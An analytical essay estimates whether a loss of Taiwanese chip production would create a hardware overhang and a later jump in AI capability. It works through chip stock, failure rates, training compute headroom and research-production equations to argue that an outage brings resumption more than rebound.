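# Hardware overhang and rebound after a loss of Taiwanese chip supply

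## The argument and the background it needs

Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips that train and run advanced AI systems. A war, a blockade or a long power failure could stop those factories and cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips. Researchers could still improve algorithms on the machines they already had, and engineers could still design better chips to be made once production resumed. Forecasters use the term "hardware overhang" for a gap between the capability AI developers have and the capability they could quickly reach once a restriction on computing power ends. Anyone who hopes that a slowdown in AI would buy time for safety research has reason to ask whether a loss of Taiwanese supply would open such a gap, and how fast it would close when the factories reopened.

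The argument that it would open one, and that the result would be dangerous, runs like this:

1. Taiwan's chip factories stop, and the supply of new AI chips collapses.
2. Researchers go on improving algorithms, and engineers go on improving chip designs.
3. After some months or years, manufacturing returns.
4. The gains of the intervening period arrive together, and AI capability jumps.
5. The jump makes takeoff faster, so the delay is worth less for safety than its length suggests.

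"Takeoff" is the passage from AI with roughly human-level research ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens.

The argument is worth taking seriously. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research group Forethought, makes a much stronger claim than step 2 needs. It argues that once AI systems can do all of AI research themselves, software progress alone could plausibly make AI advance faster and faster on constant hardware. The fourth step is suspect because it assumes that nobody could use anything learned during the outage until the factories reopened, which is plainly false for a good part of what people learn.

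### Counting compute

Physical compute is the number of operations that chips can perform. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less physical compute to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is the product of the two. It measures how much physical compute an older method would need to do what a developer can do today.

Suppose a developer needs 100 units of physical compute to train a model to a given test score. A year later, better methods reach the same score with 50 units, so algorithmic efficiency has doubled. If the developer still owns 100 units of hardware, its effective compute is now 200 units.

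The table extends the example to a two-year outage. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. Efficiency doubles every year whatever happens, and the compute stock (all the AI chips installed and working) doubles every year except while the factories are shut.

| End of year | Algorithmic efficiency | Physical compute, no outage | Effective compute, no outage | Physical compute, outage in years 1 and 2 | Effective compute, outage in years 1 and 2 |
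|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 200 | 400 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 4 | 400 | 1,600 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 8 | 800 | 6,400 | 200 | 1,600 |

Effective compute keeps growing through the outage, but at half the usual yearly factor. This assumes that efficiency keeps doubling on a frozen stock of chips, which is generous because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

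### What Taiwan makes

The processors that do the arithmetic in an AI system are leading-edge logic chips, which have the smallest transistors. Taiwan controls more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times in spring 2026. That figure covers chips for phones and weapons as well as data centres, so it is not strictly a share of AI chips. But Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all design AI processors, have no viable alternative to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) at the scale they need, according to the same column. TSMC is a foundry, which means it manufactures chips to other firms' designs.

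A finished processor is no use until it has gone through advanced packaging, in which a factory joins it to memory chips on a shared base so that data can move between them quickly enough. The 90 per cent figure understates the dependence on Taiwan, because even chips from American factories have to travel there for packaging, as The Straits Times column points out. A new chip factory, or fab, in Arizona would do little for the AI supply in an outage unless its chips could be packaged outside Taiwan.

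AI servers also depend on Taiwanese suppliers. In *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, which came out in September 2026 from the Council on Foreign Relations, Sherry Hsiao counts 150 Taiwanese supply-chain partners behind Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next-generation AI platform. AMD's competing Helios system relies on Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware Precision Industries, which package chips, and on Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, which build servers. OpenAI also chose TSMC to make Jalapeño, its first in-house AI chip. Because these are names and counts rather than market shares, they are a better guide to how many separate businesses would have to restart than to how much of the world's output would be lost.

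The United States has been trying to move some of this chip manufacturing to its own soil. Its 2022 Chips Act authorised 52 billion dollars in subsidies, and companies have since announced more than 100 projects worth over 500 billion dollars. President Trump expects the country to hold half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that the new plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition with China reaches a decisive stage, and cites shortages of labour and water. For now, "collapses" is a fair word in step 1, but "stops" would be too strong because TSMC's Arizona plant, Intel and the Chinese chipmakers would remain.

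### Two kinds of outage

At Davos in January 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned of an "economic apocalypse" if Taiwan "were blockaded, that capacity were destroyed". He treated a blockade and the destruction of chipmaking capacity as one event, but the rebound argument has to distinguish them.

In an intact-fab outage, the factories stop but can restart with their own tools and staff. A blockade or a long loss of power could cause one. In a destroyed-fab outage, factories, tools or skilled people are gone, and somebody has to rebuild the capacity, in Taiwan or elsewhere. A forum essay, *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, describes how each might happen. In a shooting war, one side or the other would probably destroy much of the island's chip manufacturing. If China instead imposed a blockade or seized some outlying islands to extract concessions,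 the fabs could survive and become leverage in the settlement.

Losing engineers matters as much as losing buildings. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly comes from its engineers and from knowledge that a small number of them hold. A fab that survived a war undamaged but lost those engineers should be counted as destroyed.

Step 4 requires chip supply to return suddenly, and only an intact fab could come close to that. A destroyed fab would have to be rebuilt, and the forum essay cites recovery estimates from 20 months to perhaps 15 years. If output climbs over years, the stored gains are unlikely to arrive all at once.

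Nobody has a good probability for either kind. In the spring of 2026, the betting market Polymarket put the chance of a Chinese invasion by the end of 2027 at 20 per cent, while the latest unclassified American intelligence assessment held that China's leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027. Manifold, another forecasting site, was at around 22 per cent when the forum essay appeared. Its question probably excludes blockades, which are the most likely route to an outage that leaves the fabs intact.

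### Where the idea of an overhang comes from

The term "hardware overhang" is older than the worry about Taiwan, and it originally meant nearly the opposite: more hardware than the available software could use.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) addressed an argument then common among AI optimists, that hardware to match the human brain would soon be cheap and human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades. Anders Sandberg laid out the reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software turns out to be easy, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. They will have little computing power left to run more copies, and growth from there can be no faster than the growth of hardware. If the software turns out to be hard, hardware will keep improving for years after it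 is good enough, and whoever finds the last insight can run many copies at once, or very fast ones. Sandberg called that surplus a "hardware overhang" and concluded that a late breakthrough would be a sharp one. He raised the idea of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as a precaution, but asked who would ever want to do that.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also stated the idea early, in 2012. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) calls it "computing overhang" and describes AIs copying themselves across cheap machines until they outnumber people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then brought the idea to a wide readership in *Superintelligence*. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, one of his reasons for expecting a fast takeoff was that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. *Superintelligence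 27*, the guide to a later chapter, argues that more hardware progress would mean more overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and therefore a faster intelligence explosion. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the organisation AI Impacts, still uses the term in the same sense, for existing computers that people could divert to powerful AI as soon as the software exists.

By the same reasoning, a loss of Taiwanese chips looks like good news, because less hardware means less overhang and a slower intelligence explosion. Citing Bostrom for the claim that a chip outage would create an overhang gets the direction of the effect wrong, at least in his sense of the word.

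An objection to the older idea also bears on the newer one. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion found it odd that a project would reach human-level AI without already using a lot of hardware, since if hardware was cheap and helped, the builders would surely have bought it along the way. This looks like a better objection now, given what AI companies spend on chips. It applies just as well to algorithms during a shortage, because developers who are desperate for computing power don't leave an available efficiency gain unused for two years.

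In the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, written around 2012 and updated since, Gwern Branwen asks whether governments could hold back brain emulation (running a scanned human brain as software, which would need enormous computing power) by restricting chip factories, or fabs. Branwen concludes that they could, because fabs are few, expensive and fragile, and mentions in passing that a conflict between China and Taiwan would at the least interrupt deliveries. Branwen also makes a point very close to step 2. If research continued but all the fabs were destroyed, "the knowledge would be sterile", since workshops could produce chips only in small handmade batches, and every further advance would make a batch more expensive.

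Knowledge that is unproductive without the fabs might become productive again once they return, as the rebound argument supposes. Branwen looked for such a "catch-up effect" in hard-drive prices after the 2011 floods in Thailand, a hub of the industry, and found none. This is some evidence against a rebound, though it is one case from another industry, and drive makers were merging into a handful of firms at the same time.

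The meaning of "overhang" changed when people began to argue about pausing AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes the worry about pauses with a thought experiment in which governments everywhere ban all progress in AI capabilities for five years, then lift the ban completely. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train systems with far more compute than before, and capabilities rise rapidly towards their old trend. In this debate, "overhang" came to mean the gap between what developers can do under a restriction and what they could do without it. A chip outage could produce an overhang only in this broader sense.

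### A pause and an outage leave different things behind

In the five-year thought experiment, factories keep making chips while the law bars their use in AI training. The chips pile up or go to other uses, so they are available for training as soon as the ban ends.

AI Impacts went through several hundred graphs of technical progress, and the nearest parallel it found to a hardware overhang was the land speed record. The record stalled in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, but engine makers developed the jet in the meantime. Once private buyers could get jet engines, a jet car broke the record in 1963. Two years of very rapid progress followed, though the record did not quite return to its earlier trend. Engines had kept improving while record attempts stopped, whereas losing Taiwan's chip supply would cut production of the hardware itself.

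So no chips pile up during a factory outage. When the first fab reopens, developers own the chips they owned before, minus those that have failed. Any jump would have to come from something else that people could accumulate in the meantime, and there are four candidates.

Chip design is the most obvious example of work that could continue through an outage. It is separate from manufacturing, and many chip companies own no factory. It is also slow. Intel's Pentium 4, a processor from 2000, took hundreds of engineers the full five years of the project, according to an account quoted in *Slowing Moore's Law*. Such teams could keep working during an outage up to tape-out, when a finished design goes to a factory. Afterwards, factories might skip a generation and start with the newest design. But the design has to suit a manufacturing process that the returning factory can run, and a firm that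 loses its foundry for good may have designed for a process that no longer exists.

Some algorithmic gains would also be delayed until larger clusters were built. Scale-dependent innovations pay off only at a scale of compute that nobody has yet, or pay off more as scale increases. If a method barely helps on today's largest cluster but helps a great deal on one ten times the size, most of its benefit stays unrealized until somebody builds the bigger cluster.

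Money could pile up too, if companies kept what they had meant to spend on chips, but it is the reserve most likely to shrink. A serious disruption would bring the AI investment boom "screeching to a halt", according to The Straits Times column, and would shake stock markets that depend heavily on the big technology firms. AI Impacts expects venture capital to leave a paused field quickly and skilled people to leave more slowly, though the people would also take longer to win back. A chip shortage could plausibly have the same effect. But two of AI Impacts' reasons for doubting that an overhang would follow a pause have little force here. The first is that legislatures seldom repeal a ban in full, whereas a blockade ends when the ships leave. The second is that chipmakers might slow their research if a ban took away their AI customers, but in a shortage those customers would still be trying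 to buy chips.

Finally, crews can build data-centre sites, with their cooling and power supply, because work such as pouring concrete or connecting a substation needs no leading-edge chips. Finished sites would provide no computing power until chips were installed, but they would remove a later bottleneck.

All four become compute only through new chips. The speed of the jump after an outage therefore depends on how many chips the factories can make, whereas after a pause it depends on how fast developers can put existing hardware to work.

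Ordinary algorithmic gains are not on the list because nobody has to store them. When a researcher finds a way to train the same model with half the compute, the laboratory probably applies it to its existing chips within weeks, so AI capability improves while the fabs are still down. In the table's example, these gains alone have quadrupled effective compute by the end of the second year. When the factories return in the third year and the chip stock doubles as it used to, effective compute quadruples in that year, as it would have without an outage. This is a resumption, meaning that growth returns to its old rate without making up the lost ground.

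A rebound, meaning growth faster than before the outage, requires the chip stock itself to grow faster than it used to. If better designs and unspent money let the stock quadruple in the third year, effective compute rises eightfold. Catching up completely within that year would require the stock to grow from 100 units to 800. The reopened factories would have to supply 700 units of new compute in twelve months, seven times what they would have delivered in the first year of the outage had they never closed.

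## The stock of AI chips while new supply is cut off

The worked example held the compute stock at exactly 100 units for two years. A real stock would drift, because some chips break, owners scrap others, and a few deliveries would still get through. Over any one year:

*stock next year = stock this year − failures and retirements + new deliveries*

Normally, deliveries of AI chips exceed losses by so much that the stock multiplies. After a halt in Taiwan, deliveries fall towards zero, and the stock is "frozen" only if the few remaining deliveries roughly equal the losses, which are also small.

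### How much compute there is

The best public counts of AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, or H100e. *AI Chip Sales* defines one H100e as the peak rate at which an Nvidia H100 does 8-bit arithmetic, so a Google TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast, counts as 2.3 H100e.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million H100e were running, since a chip takes one or two quarters to get from sale to operation. The total had tripled in a year, and it grew 2.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the same quarter of 2026, as Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a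 year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

If the stock kept growing at 2.6 times a year, designers would have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, some 30 million of it in that year. This is an extrapolation, but the pace is plausible, since Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts one product line, the Google TPUs that Broadcom supplies, at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026. The calculations below assume a stock of 50 million H100e at the time of a hypothetical halt on 1 January 2027. Most of it would be physically safe from a war over Taiwan, because 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States.

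### How fast the stock would wear out

Epoch AI's count ignores retirements, reasoning that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that old chips hardly matter in a market growing this fast. The point about old chips still mostly holds in a two-year outage. Epoch AI's quarterly records add up to only about 1.6 million H100e sold by the end of 2023. If every chip lasted exactly five years, the stock would therefore shrink by about 3 per cent during a halt through 2027 and 2028. With a four-year life the loss would be about 13 per cent, and with a three-year life 40 per cent.

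The longer lifetimes are more realistic in a shortage. Owners usually retire a working chip because a new one does more with the same electricity and floor space, and that reason disappears when nobody can buy a new one. Chips would still break down, including young ones, and the spare parts to repair them may come from the factories that have stopped. Good public data on failure rates is scarce, so the rates used here are only illustrative. If 5 per cent of the stock failed each year, about 90 per cent would be left after two years, compared with 81 per cent if 10 per cent failed each year.

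A longer halt would be worse than these figures suggest. Because the stock has grown rapidly, most of it is young and would reach the end of its life at about the same time. If chips last five years, the 50 million would shrink to 30 million by the end of 2030 and to zero during 2031. An outage that left the fabs intact would probably be over by then, but rebuilding destroyed fabs might take longer.

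### What would still arrive

The pipeline is easiest to follow backwards, from the data centre to the fab.

Chips that have been bought but not yet switched on are the closest to use. Epoch AI's figures put these at between 4 and 8 million H100e at the end of 2025. If sales had stopped then, the running stock would still have grown over the next three to six months, either by a quarter (from 16 million to 20 million) or by two-thirds (from 12 million to 20 million). So the running stock might keep growing in the first months of an outage.

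However, a blockade could trap some of that cushion in Taiwan. Nvidia and other designers may record a sale when a chip goes to a server manufacturer, before any cloud company has it. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025, so much of the delay between sale and use may now come before chips reach the cloud company. Any chips that Taiwan's server manufacturers were holding on the island would stay there.

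Earlier stages of the supply chain hold packaged chips, memory and half-finished wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. A blockade would trap the wafers in Taiwan, and a sudden loss of power could ruin them. Inventories elsewhere are probably small, because companies that can't meet demand have little to stockpile. *TSMC Risk*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, quotes executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta saying that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. It also quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, relaying a customer's message that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Memory might be an exception, since makers outside Taiwan could keep producing it, but it would still have to go through advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a finding that packaging and memory were already the constraints on AI chip production in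 2025.

The stock of running chips would therefore probably keep growing for three to six months. If the fabs stopped but the ports and packaging plants kept working, finished wafers might extend that growth by a few months, though this is a guess.

### Factories outside Taiwan in the first year

TSMC's Arizona site is the obvious source of replacement chips. In June 2026 only the first of its fabs there was producing chips, and three more were under construction, according to LaPedus in *TSMC, Amkor Form Packaging/Test Partnership*. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported the same month that many chips made in Arizona were still sent to Asia for packaging.

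To close this gap, TSMC announced that the packaging company Amkor would package chips in Peoria, near the Phoenix fabs, and the two firms now have a ten-year agreement. TSMC also intends to open its own advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029. If the halt began at the end of 2026, these plans would come too late to help much in the first year. Arizona would go on making AI wafers, and many of them would sit in storage. These wafers are a small exception to the rule that no chips pile up during an outage, because they could become processors fairly soon after packaging resumed.

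Samsung and Intel have their own leading-edge factories, but they could not quickly start making Nvidia's chips. Getting a chip to work on a new manufacturing process takes years, according to Stratechery, so in the first year the two companies could make only what they were already set up to make. Tesla is the first major customer of Samsung's new plants in Texas, and Nvidia's collaboration with Intel on AI chips is recent. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that even after all the American projects now under way, the United States would have only about 10 per cent of world chip output in 2030.

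Chinese factories would presumably keep making Huawei's AI chips, at least if the war did not reach them. About 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, including imports, so domestic production must be a smaller share. Developers outside China would probably get none of these chips.

A generous assumption is that all these sources together would deliver 3 million H100e in a year, a tenth of what the world received in 2026. If 5 per cent of the stock fails, the equation gives 50 − 2.5 + 3, or 50.5 million after a year. With half those deliveries and twice the failures, it gives 46.5 million. The stock changes by 7 per cent or less in both cases, so "frozen" is a fair description.

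### Why standing still costs so much

Most of the AI chips that would normally exist two years from now have not been made yet, so a two-year freeze in supply would leave a large shortfall. If the stock normally multiplies by *g* each year, the missing share after two years is 1 − 1/*g*², ignoring retirements. The shortfall would be much smaller in a slow-growing industry. If the stock of lorries normally grows by 3 per cent a year, closing the factories for two years leaves the world about 6 per cent short.

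| Yearly growth without an outage | Share of compute missing after one year | Share missing after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 times (as in 2025) | 67% | 89% |
| 2.6 times (year to mid-2026) | 62% | 85% |
| 2.0 times | 50% | 75% |
| 1.5 times | 33% | 56% |

If the stock of 50 million H100e had grown by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would have reached nearly 340 million by the end of 2028. Whether chips last four years or five affects the stock far less than the loss of that growth.

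The stock of AI chips might well have grown more slowly even without the cutoff. TSMC's capital spending was roughly flat from 2021 to 2024, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said that the 52 to 56 billion dollars it planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. But even if the stock would otherwise have grown only 1.5 times a year, after two years without new supply there would be less than half as much compute as there would have been.

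Counting in H100e may also understate the loss to companies that sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Serving agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and Li finds that capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in the year when raw compute grew 2.6 times. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the world's peak compute by mid-2026 but about 73 per cent of its agent capacity. The 4.6 figure is a modelled estimate, and in a test with one large model the newest Blackwell systems reached only about half the predicted throughput. Epoch AI expects the next Nvidia generation to bring a smaller improvement, so the extra loss from a halt in 2027 would probably be smaller than the past year implies.

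### How one developer could keep scaling

A developer could still increase its training compute while the world's total stock of AI chips is frozen. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites an Epoch AI breakdown of compute growth for models trained since 2018: about 1.7 times a year from using more chips, 1.5 times from longer runs and 1.4 times from faster chips. These multiply to about 3.6, so they don't account for all of the recent growth. An outage would soon end the gains from faster chips, but a developer could still train for longer, or use more chips by taking them from other uses.

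A laboratory that could not get new chips could still train larger models by giving training a larger share of the chips it already had. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, split roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Most of the research half probably went to experiments rather than final training runs, as it did in 2024. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30 per cent utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, eight times as many as the largest training run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would take about 15 months to grow eightfold. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that laboratories could keep up the fivefold pace for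 another one to two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, though it assumed that their total compute would still be growing.

No company would turn off its products and experiments for three months, so the usable headroom is smaller. Training for longer helps somewhat, since 180 days gives twice the compute of 90. Normally, the arrival of faster chips is a reason to keep runs short, and an outage removes that reason. But algorithms would still be improving, so a developer that commits its machines to a very long run may finish with a model that a later, shorter run could beat.

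The other source is the chips that everyone else is using. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of running AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, which brings them to about 80 per cent in five years. If the world total stopped growing, the same quadrupling would bring them to 80 per cent in one year.

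The richest AI developers are unlikely to get hold of all the existing chips. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 per cent of the stock, according to Epoch AI, and some of them train rival models or use their chips to choose advertisements. But owners will rent out chips if the price is high enough. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to 15 billion dollars a year, more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. The hourly price of AI chips had already risen by about 30 per cent in 2026, while the factories were running normally. In an outage, the richest developers could outbid the others for a while. The most capable models might then keep improving at almost their usual pace through the first year, while smaller companies and university groups lost access to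 chips.

The location of existing chips is another limit. The computing power of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and new chips made that possible. During a halt, a developer that wanted more computing power for a training run than one site had would have to move servers in from other sites or spread the run across several sites.

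Training also competes with paying customers for chips. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer that moves chips from users to training gives up revenue it needs to outbid its rivals. Once it has acquired all the outside chips it can afford, it can expand its training runs only by taking chips from its users or its experiments, and running fewer experiments slows progress in algorithms.

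## How far algorithmic research depends on growing compute

In the worked example of a two-year outage, algorithmic efficiency kept doubling while the stock of chips did not grow. The more past progress came from growth in experiment compute, the compute that laboratories use to test research ideas, the more optimistic that assumption is.

### The ideas equation

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. It makes the rate of discovery depend on how much effort goes into research and on how much people have already discovered. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it to AI:

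*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *E* is experiment compute, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra experiment compute helps. Doubling experiment compute doubles the speed of improvement if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 40 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because experiments that run at the same time partly duplicate each other. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.

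Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, which is proportional to *E^λ / A^β*. So every improvement in *A* makes the next percentage gain harder, and growth stays steady only if experiment compute rises fast enough to compensate. The two effects cancel when

*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E*

The paper then connects algorithms to what AI systems can do. Its measure of capability is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a given reliability. Whitfill and his co-authors assume that the horizon depends on effective training compute, *A × C*, where *C* is physical training compute. If 1 per cent more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, then

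*growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)*

Suppose that training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate as a laboratory's total research compute. Substituting the steady-growth result for *A* gives

*growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute*

Capability growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve capability growth. This depends on γ being constant. The paper infers that it is, because time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly steady rates until 2025. It also compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the models in each family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as predicted, with γ at about 0.45, but the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models. The comparison has only 30 data points from two families,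 so it is only a rough check.

The paper's forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80 per cent of the time arrives 7 years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slowdown. If γ falls as models grow, the delays are even longer.

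The model assumes that experiment compute is the only research input that matters. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the assumption rules out a runaway improvement in software alone. Adding researchers, whether human or AI, cannot speed up algorithmic progress in this model. The model is a good starting point for studying an outage because it shows roughly how bad a freeze would be if people could do nothing to make up for the missing chips.

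### Two years without more experiment compute

In the steady-growth result, the rate of algorithmic progress is λ/β times the growth rate of compute, so progress eventually stops if compute stops growing. The paper ignores the transition to steady growth because it has a half-life of months when compute is growing very fast. For example, if experiment compute triples every year and λ is 1, the gap to steady growth halves about every eight months. But in the ideas equation, the speed of the transition is proportional to compute growth. With no compute growth there is no such half-life, and progress fades slowly for years. A two-year outage would fall entirely within the transition.

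The paper does not work out this case, so the figures that follow are a new calculation from its equation. If *E* is constant, *A* starts at 1 and efficiency was growing at a rate *g* when the freeze began, the solution is

*A(t) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)*

Setting *g* to ln 3 means that efficiency was tripling every year, which is a common estimate.

| | Efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Yearly growth factor at the end of year 2 |
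|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 3.0 | 9.0 | 243 | 3.0 |
| Freeze, β = 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 14 | 1.7 |
| Freeze, β = 1 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Freeze, β = 2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

Algorithmic progress starts to slow immediately but continues. At β = 1, the growth rate of efficiency halves in 11 months, but efficiency still more than triples over two years.

The lower values of β are easier to believe. The ratio λ/β can be estimated from past progress, but neither exponent can be estimated alone. The OpenAI figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) imply a ratio of about 0.95. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 1, because efficiency, staff and compute all roughly tripled each year. If the ratio is near 1, β = 2 requires λ to be nearly 2, so doubling the experiments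 would almost quadruple the speed of improvement. That is hard to reconcile with researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, β is in about the same range, and two years with experiment compute frozen yield a 3.2- to 4.4-fold gain. Counted in doublings, that is between half and two-thirds of normal progress.

The starting rate of software progress is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. A higher starting rate would increase both the gains during a freeze and the shortfall against trend.

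The effect on capability is larger than the effect on algorithms, because training compute stops growing too. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured up to 2025, time horizons grow about 11-fold in two years. If training compute froze but algorithms kept to their trend, time horizons would grow about 2.7-fold, assuming γ = 0.45. Slower algorithmic progress would reduce this to between 1.7-fold and 2-fold. Most of the lost capability therefore comes from the missing training compute.

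A laboratory could postpone the loss of growth in training compute by moving chips from experiments to training, but this would slow algorithmic progress further. With both exponents at 1, halving experiment compute on the first day of the freeze cuts the two-year gain in efficiency from 3.2 times to 2.1 times. Doubling experiment compute by taking chips from paying customers raises the gain to 5.4 times.

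### Whether more researchers could make up for missing chips

An appendix to the same paper accounts for human researchers by replacing *E* with a product of compute and labour, each raised to a fixed power, so that more of one can partly offset a lack of the other. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The appendix cites Ho and Whitfill for a labour exponent of 0.67, but they give 0.67 as the exponent for compute. Swapping the exponents makes labour less important and brings the result closer to 50 per cent.

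Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year. If that growth continued while compute was frozen for two years, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 3.9 times, compared with 3.2 times if staff also stayed constant. This assumes that compute has two-thirds of the weight in research input and that β is 1. The 3.9 figure is probably optimistic, since a collapse in AI investment would also slow hiring.

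Multiplying the inputs together builds in an assumption about how easily labour replaces compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising firm will use 10 per cent more compute per researcher if σ is 1, more than that if σ is above 1, and less if it is below 1. If σ is zero, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

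Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. With raw compute as the research input, the estimate was 2.58, which would mean researchers and compute substitute easily for each other. With the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model as the input, it was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

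The two results come from the same history. Raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on it. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for the alternative, in this case researchers' labor. But frontier models grew so fast that a single experiment near frontier size became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. If compute is measured in these experiments, laboratories spent a growing share on it as its price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

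Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the data are poor. Headcounts include sales and operations staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every firm in every year. An error in that ratio would do no harm if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, the result for frontier experiments could be badly distorted. The higher estimate also falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 would make compute and labour complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu,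 call the findings inconclusive.

The disagreement matters less than it seems for a short freeze. The table shows how much total research effort grows when research labour increases and compute stays fixed. This is another new calculation, and it assumes that compute initially accounts for two-thirds of research spending.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
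| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 20 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

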